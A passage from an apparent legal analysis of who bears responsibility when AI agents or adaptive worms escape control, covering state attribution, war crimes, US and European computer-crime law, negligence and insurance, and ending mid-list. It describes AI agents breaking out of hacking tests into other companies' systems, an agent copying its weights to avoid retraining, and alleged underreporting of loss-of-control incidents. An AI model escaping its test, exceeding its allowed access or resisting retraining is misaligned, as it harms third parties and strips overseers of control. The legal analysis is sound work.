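One of the Tallinn experts' examples fits a worm closely. A state authorises a company to attack another state's industrial control systems, and the malware also spreads to a third state and causes damage there. That damage is also attributable to the authorising state. The state would not be responsible if the company used the malware against a different country for its own reasons.

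Article 11 applies only when a state adopts conduct, and approval alone is not adoption. A government can praise a gang's worm, or decline to condemn it, without becoming responsible for it. Using its own cyber forces to protect the gang from countermeasures, so that the worm could continue on the state's behalf, would go further than approval. Suppose that a company's agent escapes from a test and installs copies of itself in a rival country's foreign ministry. If the company's government did not order the release, being pleased about it does not amount to adoption. If the government then told the company to keep the copies running and hand over what they collected, it would be responsible for the operation from then on, under article 8 if not under article 11.

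### Is the agent a tool or a state organ?

Haataja's conclusions are based on the idea that an agent is a tool. On this view, an autonomous system pursues a goal that people gave it earlier, without needing further instructions, so people still control it, but in advance. Haataja's example is Mayhem, which won a 2016 competition for automatic hacking systems run by DARPA, a US military research agency. Mayhem decided for itself which flaws to patch and which opponents to attack, and its decisions often surprised its developers. But they had built it to win the competition, and it was pursuing that goal. If an army had used Mayhem against another state, the operation would clearly have been the army's.

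Haataja also argues that software can never act outside its instructions because it can only do what its programming allows. This is less convincing for today's agents, because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and it can end up able to do much that nobody instructed it to do. The intrusion into Hugging Face fits the argument reasonably well. OpenAI describes its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test they had been set, so they were pursuing a human goal, though by means that no human had approved. But an agent that copied its own weights to avoid retraining, as Claude 3 Opus appeared to do in an experiment, would be pursuing a goal that nobody had given it.

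The tool view still works in such a case, for the simpler reason that a state's decision to run an agent is the conduct of its officials, whether or not the agent then follows its instructions.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that existing law makes the state responsible through the commander who decides to deploy a weapon. Pacholska imagines a military base with an automatic defence system. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base carrying machetes, and the system identifies them as attackers. In one version, it fires without human approval. The commander has failed to take feasible precautions by using a system that fires without a separate check of the target. Because the commander is an organ of the state, the state is responsible.

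In the other version, the commander asks human sentries to check, and they make the same mistake as the machine. If the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that nobody violated the principle of distinction, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. Israel, New Zealand and the United States read an element of intent into that principle, though some scholars disagree. On that view, no state is responsible for the villagers' deaths, but this gap is in the law of armed conflict and would exist even if the base had no AI.

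Pacholska nevertheless finds it unfair for a state's responsibility to depend on blaming a commander. A system might pass its legal review, work well in tests that closely resembled the battlefield, and then fail. Pacholska therefore proposes making states directly responsible for fully autonomous weapons by treating the weapons as agents of the state, much like state organs. The proposal would be new law, but it draws on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees no reason why the idea could not extend to objects.

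The proposal would apply to systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and that nobody can stop once they engage a target. Pacholska wrote in 2022 that no such weapon existed. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 comes closer because it sometimes rewrote its own code and could in principle run without a central off switch, but it kept the goal its makers had set.

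Treating a worm as an organ of the state would be mostly unnecessary for attribution, because if a state's army releases a worm, the release is already attributable to the state. It is often harder to show a breach, because rules such as proportionality depend on what somebody could reasonably have expected. If the worm itself is the organ, it is hard to say whose expectations count. Pacholska leaves open how the rules on organs would apply to something that is not human. Until that is settled, it seems better to judge the people who planned and launched the worm.

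A state can also be at fault before anyone launches an AI system. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* points out that a state may be responsible if it develops or buys a system without making sure that the system complies with international law.

Haataja argues that a state also could not avoid responsibility by making its software a legal person, as it might set up a company. The Commission used the word "entity" broadly, and software that depends completely on a state could count as one of its organs under article 4, whatever its status in national law.

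### What if the agent exceeds its orders?

Article 7 makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their orders, if they were acting in an official capacity. In the classic case, decided in 1929, Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, took him to their barracks and later killed him. They had no authority to do so, but Mexico was responsible because they had worn their uniforms and used the barracks.

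Official and private conduct are harder to tell apart online, where there are no uniforms to look at. Haataja imagines an official who alters Stuxnet, against orders, so that it also disrupts a private Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. If the altered worm uses servers known to belong to a state's cyber force, the injured state will reasonably see it as a state operation.

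An AI agent is not an official, so article 7 does not apply to its own disobedience. Attribution depends on the capacity in which people were using it. Suppose an army unit deploys an agent to monitor enemy networks, and the agent starts copying itself through a neutral country without an order. The unit was acting officially when it deployed the agent, so on Haataja's account the copying is attributable to the state. It could therefore violate the neutral country's sovereignty, though not the ban on intervention.

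The state might plead *force majeure*, a defence for events beyond its control that make it impossible to comply with the law. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon usually falls under this defence, while an overlooked design failure may not. An agent that spreads because its training or instructions allowed it to is much more like a design failure than a mechanical malfunction. The defence is also unavailable to a state that accepted the risk of the event, and a state arguably accepts that risk when it gives an agent hacking tools and network access.

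The link to the state is weaker if it was working through private hackers, because article 7 does not cover them. The state answers for their excesses only if these were incidental to the mission. Suppose a state tells a gang to break into one company, and the gang's agent, without being told to, copies itself to the systems of that company's customers. If the agant was looking for a password that would get it into the company, the spread was probably incidental, so the state would answer for it. If the gang had also told the agent to collect ransoms, the state would not answer for the ransoms.

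### What must a state do about other people's releases?

Most malicious private releases, and company releases that no state ordered, are not acts of any state. But a state may still have a duty of due diligence, which requires it to act against serious harm to other states coming from its territory. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own failure and not for the worm, which can greatly affect what it owes. In the Bosnian case, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide but did not order it to pay compensation, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings.

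The duty goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held it responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others.

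Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies this duty to cyber operations. Under the manual, the duty arises if an operation from a state's territory affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences there, and the first state knows or should know about the operation. That state must then take all feasible measures to end it. What is feasible depends on the state's means, so a poor country with a few specialists is expected to do less than a rich one with a large cyber agency. Most of the manual's experts rejected a general duty to prevent harmful operations or to monitor networks for them.

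States disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan are among those that say it is. The United States, Britain and Israel have said that they do not see enough state practice to support such a rule, and New Zealand has said it is not yet convinced that one exists. All four accept a voluntary UN norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The United States would have the most to do under a binding duty, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, but it denies that it is legally bound.

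Even if the duty were binding, the United States would probably not have breached it in July 2026. Hugging Face is also an American company, so the main intrusion hardly affected another state's rights. Nor could the FBI have learned whose agents were responsible in time to stop them. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect them with its own tests until the following weekend. Australia was a foreign victim, because an OpenAI agent reached its non-public government information, but reading some information may not be serious enough.

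An escaped worm that was still spreading would be a clearer case. Suppose a company's agent gets out of a test and begins disabling hospital computers in a neighbouring country. The company's government would have to act once it knew, or should have known, what was happening. It could, for example, order the company to shut down the servers that run the agent's model. That order would achieve very little if the agent had copied an open-weight model along with itself.

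The duty would then extend to every state that has infected machines on its territory. If the worm were using a server in Finland to plan break-ins in Brazil, Finland would have to get the server disconnected once it knew. This could help contain the worm, since national authorities can reach hosting companies that a foreign victim cannot. But the worm would move faster than most requests for help, and some of the states it reached would lack both the staff and the will to respond.

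The developer of an open-weight model publishes files that somebody else may later use to build a worm. Publishing them is not itself a harmful cyber operation, and the developer's home country cannot recall them. A duty to end a harmful operation therefore gives that country nothing useful to do unless the worm also runs on machines in its territory.

These examples show a weakness in the Tallinn experts' version of the duty, which requires states to respond to harm they know about. By the time a state knows, self-propagating code may have spread too far to recall. Environmental law goes further by requiring a state to take precautions, usually including a risk assessment, before it allows an activity that risks significant cross-border harm. For AI, a state might check how a company isolates its hacking tests and require it to report escapes immediately.

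AI testing involves a small number of known companies, and a state can inspect it without monitoring the public. The usual objection to preventive duties in cyberspace, that a state could meet them only by watching everyone's internet traffic, is therefore much weaker here. The general risk is also now known. OpenAI said after the intrusion that it expected such incidents to become more common. But few states have accepted a preventive duty of this kind in cyberspace, so the case for one is, for now, an argument about what the law should be.

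### Can a commander be guilty of a war crime?

State responsibility leads to claims between governments, not prison sentences. But individuals can be criminally responsible for a release in an armed conflict if it amounts to a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or, in a war between states, against civilian objects. By default, its crimes require both intent and knowledge.

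Jain applies this to three soldiers who use an autonomous cyber tool that then attacks civilians. The first knew that it would attack them and wanted it to, and can be guilty. The second had no reason to doubt that the tool would comply with the law and is not to blame. The third had reason to suspect that something might go wrong and used the tool anyway. That is reckless or negligent but falls short of knowledge and intent, which leaves what lawyers call a responsibility gap.

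Adaptive worms are likely to put many soldiers in this position, because users know they cannot predict where such a worm will go. The gap may even give officers a reason to skip testing, since an officer whose engineers had found that a worm attacked hospitals in nearly every test could hardly deny knowing what it would do. Without those tests, the officer could say that such attacks were only a possibility.

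Courts can narrow the gap by inferring intent from the circumstances. In *Galić*, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that a shell that hit an open-air market in Sarajevo on 5 February 1994 had been aimed at the market. There were no military targets nearby, and the tribunal concluded that the attack on civilians was intentional or reckless. With a worm, the prompt could be important evidence. For example, it would be difficult to explain why someone told a worm released on a health ministry's network to encrypt everything it could reach.

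But a court can safely draw such an inference only if there is no other reasonable explanation, and with an adaptive worm there often is one. For example, the model may have misread a file and classified a clinic as a barracks. The Yugoslav tribunal could also convict for recklessness, which the Rome Statute generally does not allow. The prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, including who released the worm. Jain argues that courts apply this standard more flexibly than people assume, but accepts that some cases will still be impossible to prosecute successfully. In those cases, Jain would rather pursue the state or armed group that used the tool than stretch criminal law to cover them.

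Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, consider whether command responsibility offers another route to accountability. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The commander must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress crimes that they knew or should have known about, and that failure must have a causal link to the crimes. "Should have known" covers negligence, so this rule could apply to an officer who never tested a worm.

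Command responsibility normally concerns soldiers, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon can also be a subordinate because, like a soldier, it makes some decisions by itself within a system of command. The commander gives it orders, can monitor and correct it, and can withdraw it. On this view, a commander must make sure that a cyber weapon has been properly tested, limit where and how long it operates, and deactivate it if it is about to commit a crime. If the weapon is on a closed enemy network where nobody can reach it, the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there.

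Buchan and Tsagourias reject technical ignorance as an excuse. Commanders should know their weapons' limits, follow reports of defects and question the information a weapon sends back. They do not have to foresee everything a learning system might do, but a reasonable commander would not deploy one where it had not been tested and could not be controlled.

Treating the weapon as a subordinate raises two difficulties. First, the doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate, and software cannot have the guilty mind that most crimes require. Second, the commander must have effective control over the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander is not responsible under this doctrine for a rogue weapon, one that pursues its own goal outside the framework of command. They also think a commander's control is questionable when the weapon operates where nobody can communicate with it.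 An adaptive worm that carries its own model may be in that position, so releasing a less controllable worm might give an officer a better defence.

The ordinary form of the doctrine avoids both problems. If soldiers knowingly use a worm against civilians and their commander does nothing to stop them, the commander can be responsible, as for any other crime by those soldiers. When the agent acts without an order, there may be no soldier who knowingly used the worm. Prosecutors would then have to show that somebody learned what the agent was doing and chose to let it continue, with the intent and knowledge that the crime requires.

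Programmers are even harder to hold responsible. Buchan and Tsagourias think that a programmer could count as a commander only in very exceptional cases, when they share real control over how the weapon behaves in a particular operation. Developers, manufacturers and the officials who approve a weapon for military use would normally fall outside command responsibility, though they might still be liable under national law.

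## Who can be prosecuted or sued under national law?

Most releases by criminals and companies break no rule of international law, so prosecutors and victims must rely on national law. The United States has dealt with such cases the longest. In 1990 a US jury convicted Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, for releasing a worm in 1988. The appeals court in his case decided what a person must intend to be guilty of spreading a worm, and lawyers still cite its decision in arguments about the AI intrusions of 2026.

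### The Morris case

According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to show how weak network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely while using little computing time, so that nobody would notice it. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up until computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Cleaning up cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

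The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, then punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. The judges rejected Morris's argument that the government also had to prove he meant to cause the loss. The 1984 version of the law had required proof of the defendant's state of mind about both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress dropped the requirement for damage and kept the one for access, mainly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files.

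Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this too, because the worm exploited holes in programs and guessed passwords to enter computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

A person who deliberately sends a worm into other people's computers could therefore be guilty even if the damage was an accident. Congress has since rewritten the offence several times. In 1994 it made transmitting harmful code a crime and created a lesser offence for doing so recklessly. In 1996 it made a change that matters a great deal for AI agents: it dropped the offence of reckless transmission and punished recklessness only where someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. The amendment notes in PolicyRisk's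 *Fraud and Related Activity in Connection with Computers* show that in 2008 Congress removed a list of serious harms from the definition of the damage offences. Most of the harms on that list now affect only the sentence.

### What does the American law require now?

The current text is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Five of its offences matter most for worms:

| Offence | What the person must do | State of mind about the result | Longest sentence for a first offence |
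|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | None required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command that does damage | Intends the damage | 10 years, or more if people are hurt |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage | Reckless about the damage | 5 years |
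| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss | None required | 1 year |
| (a)(7) | Send a threat or demand connected with damage or stolen data | Intends to extort | 5 years |

The ten-year and five-year sentences for damage apply only if the offence caused one of six harms, such as a loss of $5,000 within a year, an effect on medical care, or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. A worm that does any damage will usually reach ten computers quickly.

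The Act defines "damage" broadly, as anything that makes data, software or a computer system less intact or less available. This avoids the dispute over whether a wartime operation must break something physical. Encrypting files is clearly damage, and a prosecutor could argue that installing a worm impairs a system's integrity even if the computer keeps working. The Act also protects computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce.

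### When somebody gave the order

The gang that tells an agent to encrypt the computers of every clinic it can reach is guilty under (a)(5)(A). Its members knowingly cause the transmission of a harmful program and intend the damage, and the text does not require them to know which computers the program will enter. They are also guilty of extortion because of the ransom note. If the attack kills a patient and the gang was at least reckless about causing death, the maximum sentence is life. Another federal statute treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves, so using an agent is no defence. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes the agent in such a case as a tool that does not break the chain of intent.

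The Act also deals fairly well with a gang that orders a break-in at one firm and finds that its agent has spread to the firm's customers. The gang intentionally entered the first computer, and under (a)(5)(B) and (C) the damage must result from that conduct, but the text does not require it to occur on the same machine. If the gang knew the agent might spread and ignored the risk, prosecutors could charge it with recklessly damaging the customers' computers. If it was unaware of the risk, the lesser offence in (C) might still apply, much as the old law applied to Morris.

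Alston & Bird consider vague instructions a harder case. If a company told a capable agent to get a competitor's price list without saying how, and the agent broke into a system to get it, a court would have to decide whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for the company to have acted knowingly. Prosecutors could rely on *wilful blindness*, which requires more than carelessness. The Supreme Court defined it in 2011 as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it.

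### When nobody gave the order

A release that nobody ordered is difficult to prosecute because each of these offences requires a person to act knowingly or intentionally. For example, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without anyone at OpenAI having decided to do so.

CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That substitution matters because an American company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a "person" under the Act, which defines the term as an individual, company, government or other legal entity.

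Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. Such knowledge would be especially hard to prove in Anthropic's case, because the company had told its models that the test environment was simulated and offline. Kiran Raj, another former department official, called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended the intrusions (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

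In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Both began as computer security experiments and did things their makers had not expected. But Morris released his worm deliberately, using a computer at MIT to hide its origin, and he wanted it to enter other people's machines. The court held that he could be convicted without intending the damage, though he still had to intend the access. That intent seems to be missing in OpenAI's case.

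Other lawyers think prosecutors could argue recklessness, which broadly means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail. OpenAI told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off safeguards and left a restricted route to the outside. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk under (a)(5)(B).

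The theory's weakness is that (a)(5)(B) requires the access to be intentional, even though the damage need only be reckless. Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents, *Morris* and a 2021 civil case, and both involved intentional access. In the 2021 case, Porsche deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car and unintentionally damaged it. The offence that Congress dropped in 1996 would have come closer to covering reckless testing, although even that required somebody to transmit the code knowingly.

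Repeated intrusions could change the analysis. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to CyberScoop, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents could break into somebody's server. In many areas of law, a person who is practically certain that something will happen counts as knowing it. A company would have trouble denying knowledge if it ran the same unsafe test every week and knew that an agent broke in nearly every time. The evidence of knowledge would be much weaker if the company knew only that an agent might break in on one run in a thousand. On the facts public so far, the sceptics have the better argument about the July intrusion, at least under federal criminal law.

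The position would be different if staff discovered that an agent was spreading through other companies' computers and let it continue. Alston & Bird discuss a civil case that supports this, *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's AI browser entered password-protected Amazon accounts with its users' permission, and continued after Amazon told the company to stop. The judge applied the ordinary access rules to an AI agent and granted a preliminary injunction. In July 2026 the injunction was on hold and the appeal was still pending. Perplexity had designed its browser to use those accounts and knew that Amazon objected, so the case has little bearing on an agent that does something its maker didn't expect. It is more relevant to a company that has received a warning.

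### What have American authorities done?

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order telling prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order created no new offence. In September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models that carry out autonomous attacks "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but that it could not punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered and spread. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Tucker reported on 24 September that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

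Patel's approach would cover the extortion gang but protect most developers of open-weight models, and apparently a company whose agent escaped from a lawful test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a tougher position on civil claims, telling lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI laboratories.

A senator and a state attorney general have moved faster than the FBI. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's decisions "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company's controls had broken consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026).

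California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", broadly an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state wants an injunction, restitution, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

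This is a civil case, so California does not have to prove criminal intent, and the case does not depend on Hugging Face or any other victim deciding to sue. Four days later, Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reported that Arizona had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over AI agents' apparent infiltration of banks. An investigation does not show that anybody committed a crime, and Arizona's prosecutors may have the same difficulty proving intent as federal prosecutors.

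### Would other countries' laws make a difference?

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would probably produce a similar result. Section 1 makes it an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the necessary intent appears to be missing and says the law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system.

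Section 3 partly fills that gap. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Section 3ZA allows longer sentences, up to life in the worst cases, if such an act causes or risks serious damage to human welfare, the economy or national security. Morris might well have been convicted under section 3, because he knew he had no permission and a court could have found him reckless about the effects. But both sections require the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised, so a company that believes its agent is attacking only its own practice network lacks the required knowledge.

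The two main cybercrime treaties also focus on intentional acts. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to criminalise access to computers, damage to data and serious interference with systems "when committed intentionally" and without right. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which needs 40 ratifications to take effect, takes the same approach to these offences. Both treaties would require members to prosecute the extortion gang, but not a careless testing company.

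These are minimum requirements, and the Budapest Convention leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany and the Netherlands, a person can act intentionally by recognising a real possibility of harm and accepting it. Prosecutors there might have a better chance against a company that knew its agents escaped and carried on anyway, but they would have to prove that the company accepted the possibility of harm as well as knew about it. The Dutch criminal code also makes it an offence to negligently cause serious damage to other people's data, though the maximum prison term is only one month.

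The Budapest Convention also requires members to hold companies liable when poor supervision by a manager makes an offence possible, but only if a natural person commits the offence under the company's authority and for its benefit. This requirement does not cover a break-in by an escaped AI agent acting alone, even if a manager failed to supervise it, because the agent cannot commit an offence.

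### Can victims sue for carelessness?

Victims have better prospects in civil courts, because they can sue for negligence without proving intent. They must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The duty is easiest to establish for a company that runs an agent with hacking tools, since the company controls the activity that creates the danger. It is harder to establish for a developer that published an open-weight model months before a stranger misused it, because courts are usually reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime.

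Whether the defendant was careless depends largely on what it could foresee. In a 1947 case about a barge that drifted from its pier in New York and sank, the judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the resulting loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that sealing a test network properly costs $2 million and that an escaped worm would cause $100 million of damage. If the company can reasonably put the chance of escape at one in 1,000, the expected loss is $100,000, and the formula does not require the precaution. If it should put the chance at one in 20, the expected loss is $5 million, and leaving the network unsealed is careless. Courts do not calculate liability this mechanically, but the example shows how much a few known escapes can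 change the legal standard. L is also hard to estimate for a worm, because most of the expected damage may come from an unlikely but very large outbreak.

Mishcon de Reya therefore expect the next company to find it harder to plead ignorance. Even OpenAI may struggle to do so. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib says that somebody at OpenAI noticed the agents' first message board in May and shut it down without raising an alarm. Salib infers that staff would react so calmly only if they were used to agents trying such things, though he acknowledges that the employee may have thought only one agent was involved. California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

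The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that society should expect such incidents as technology becomes more complicated. That argument would be a poor defence in court, because a company that expects an accident has to guard against it.

### Which infection caused the loss?

A worm makes causation harder to prove because it may pass through many owners' machines. Suppose a company's agent escapes, spreads through seven other businesses and disables a dental clinic's computers. The clinic would not have been harmed without the escape, and it need not show that the company could foresee that exact route. But the company will argue that the seven businesses should have patched their systems and that the clinic should not have used a default password. In many American states, the court can then divide responsibility. If the clinic lost $200,000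 and was 30% at fault, it would recover at most $140,000.

The clinic must also prove that its infection originated with the company's agent. An adaptive worm's code and model may not be enough to prove this. If the company ran the model on its own servers, its logs might record every machine the agent entered, and an American court could order the company to hand them over. If the worm ran on infected machines, the evidence might be spread across machines belonging to hundreds of owners in several countries, or it might no longer exist.

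Many victims will have a further problem, because negligence law often does not compensate *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel*, a 1972 English case, workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but nothing for four further batches it could have melted while the power was off. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers when residents moved away because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

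A patient injured when a worm disables hospital equipment does not face this obstacle. A clinic whose files the worm encrypted would have to persuade the court that losing data is property damage, and courts differ on this. A supplier that lost only the clinic's orders would probably recover nothing. Worms tend to cause this last kind of loss, since one stopped computer can hold up many other businesses.

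Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law that best covers the losses from a release no one ordered. Its definition of "loss" includes the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion and revenue lost through an interruption of service. But a victim must sue within two years and prove a violation of the Act, which usually requires proving intent. The Act also excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Negligence law does not require intent, but it may not cover these losses.

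The extortion gang could be liable under both, but it will rarely be within reach of a court or have enough money to pay.

### Is an AI agent a defective product?

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, often without having to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Florida is testing the question in a suit against OpenAI that includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). However, that case concerns harm to people who used a chatbot. Product liability fits a company's internal research model even less well, because nobody has sold the model. The economic loss rule also usually applies to product claims.

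California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants are not automatically liable, because they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. For example, if an agent escaped from a company's test in San Francisco and caused harm, the company could not argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could argue that no careful engineer would have anticipated the flaw the agent used.

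*OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) reports cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko's view that existing law already makes whoever deployed the agent responsible. His view is broadly right about whom to sue but too simple about whether the victim would win, because AB 316 does not settle most of the hard questions of negligence.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge whether it is defective.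 A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by arguing that a hacker exploited the defect.

The directive nevertheless excludes most of the losses that a worm would cause, because only natural persons can claim compensation and only for certain kinds of harm. If a defective AI product released a worm, its victims would fare as follows:

| Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured when hospital systems fail | Yes |
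| A family's photographs are erased | Yes |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home, is ruined | Yes, but not the loss of work data on it |
| A bakery loses its accounts | No |
| A hospital pays to rebuild its network | No |

The directive also does not cover pure economic loss. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect a volunteer who publishes a model but not necessarily a company that uses a free model to attract paying customers. The directive probably would not cover an experimental agent that escapes from an American laboratory either, since its maker has not put it on the European market. Businesses can still sue under each country's ordinary rules on fault.

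### Who paid for NotPetya?

Foreign states are largely immune from suit in other countries' courts. This makes it hard for the companies that NotPetya hit in 2017 to sue Russia, which several governments blamed for the attack. A few months before the outbreak, an American appeals court rejected a Maryland resident's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The court held that American law lifts a state's immunity for such a wrong only if all of it occurred in the United States, and part of the alleged wrong had occurred abroad.

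Some of the victims turned to their insurers instead. NotPetya infected 10,000 machines at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed under its "all risks" property policies. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In effect, they wanted the court to treat NotPetya as an act of war, a legal description that the governments that condemned it had avoided.

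A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting program, whether or not a government was behind it. About $700 million of the claim was still in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, and did not disclose the terms. At least some of the cost therefore fell on insurers and, through premiums, on their other customers, while Russia paid nothing.

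Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and to set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. A company's claim for damage from an adaptive worm could then depend on technical attribution, which may be the hardest thing to establish. The exclusion would not apply if a private company's agent released the worm without anyone ordering it, so the victim might be more likely to recover its losses than after a state-backed attack.

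## Are new rules on attribution and liability needed?

Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether AI agents call for new rules or only for better enforcement of the old ones. Three cases make the proposals easier to compare:

- **The military worm.** An army sends an adaptive worm against an enemy's fuel depots. The worm escapes and shuts down hospitals in a country that has no part in the war.
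- **The criminal worm.** A gang that nobody ever identifies downloads an open-weight model and uses it to run a worm that encrypts clinics' files.
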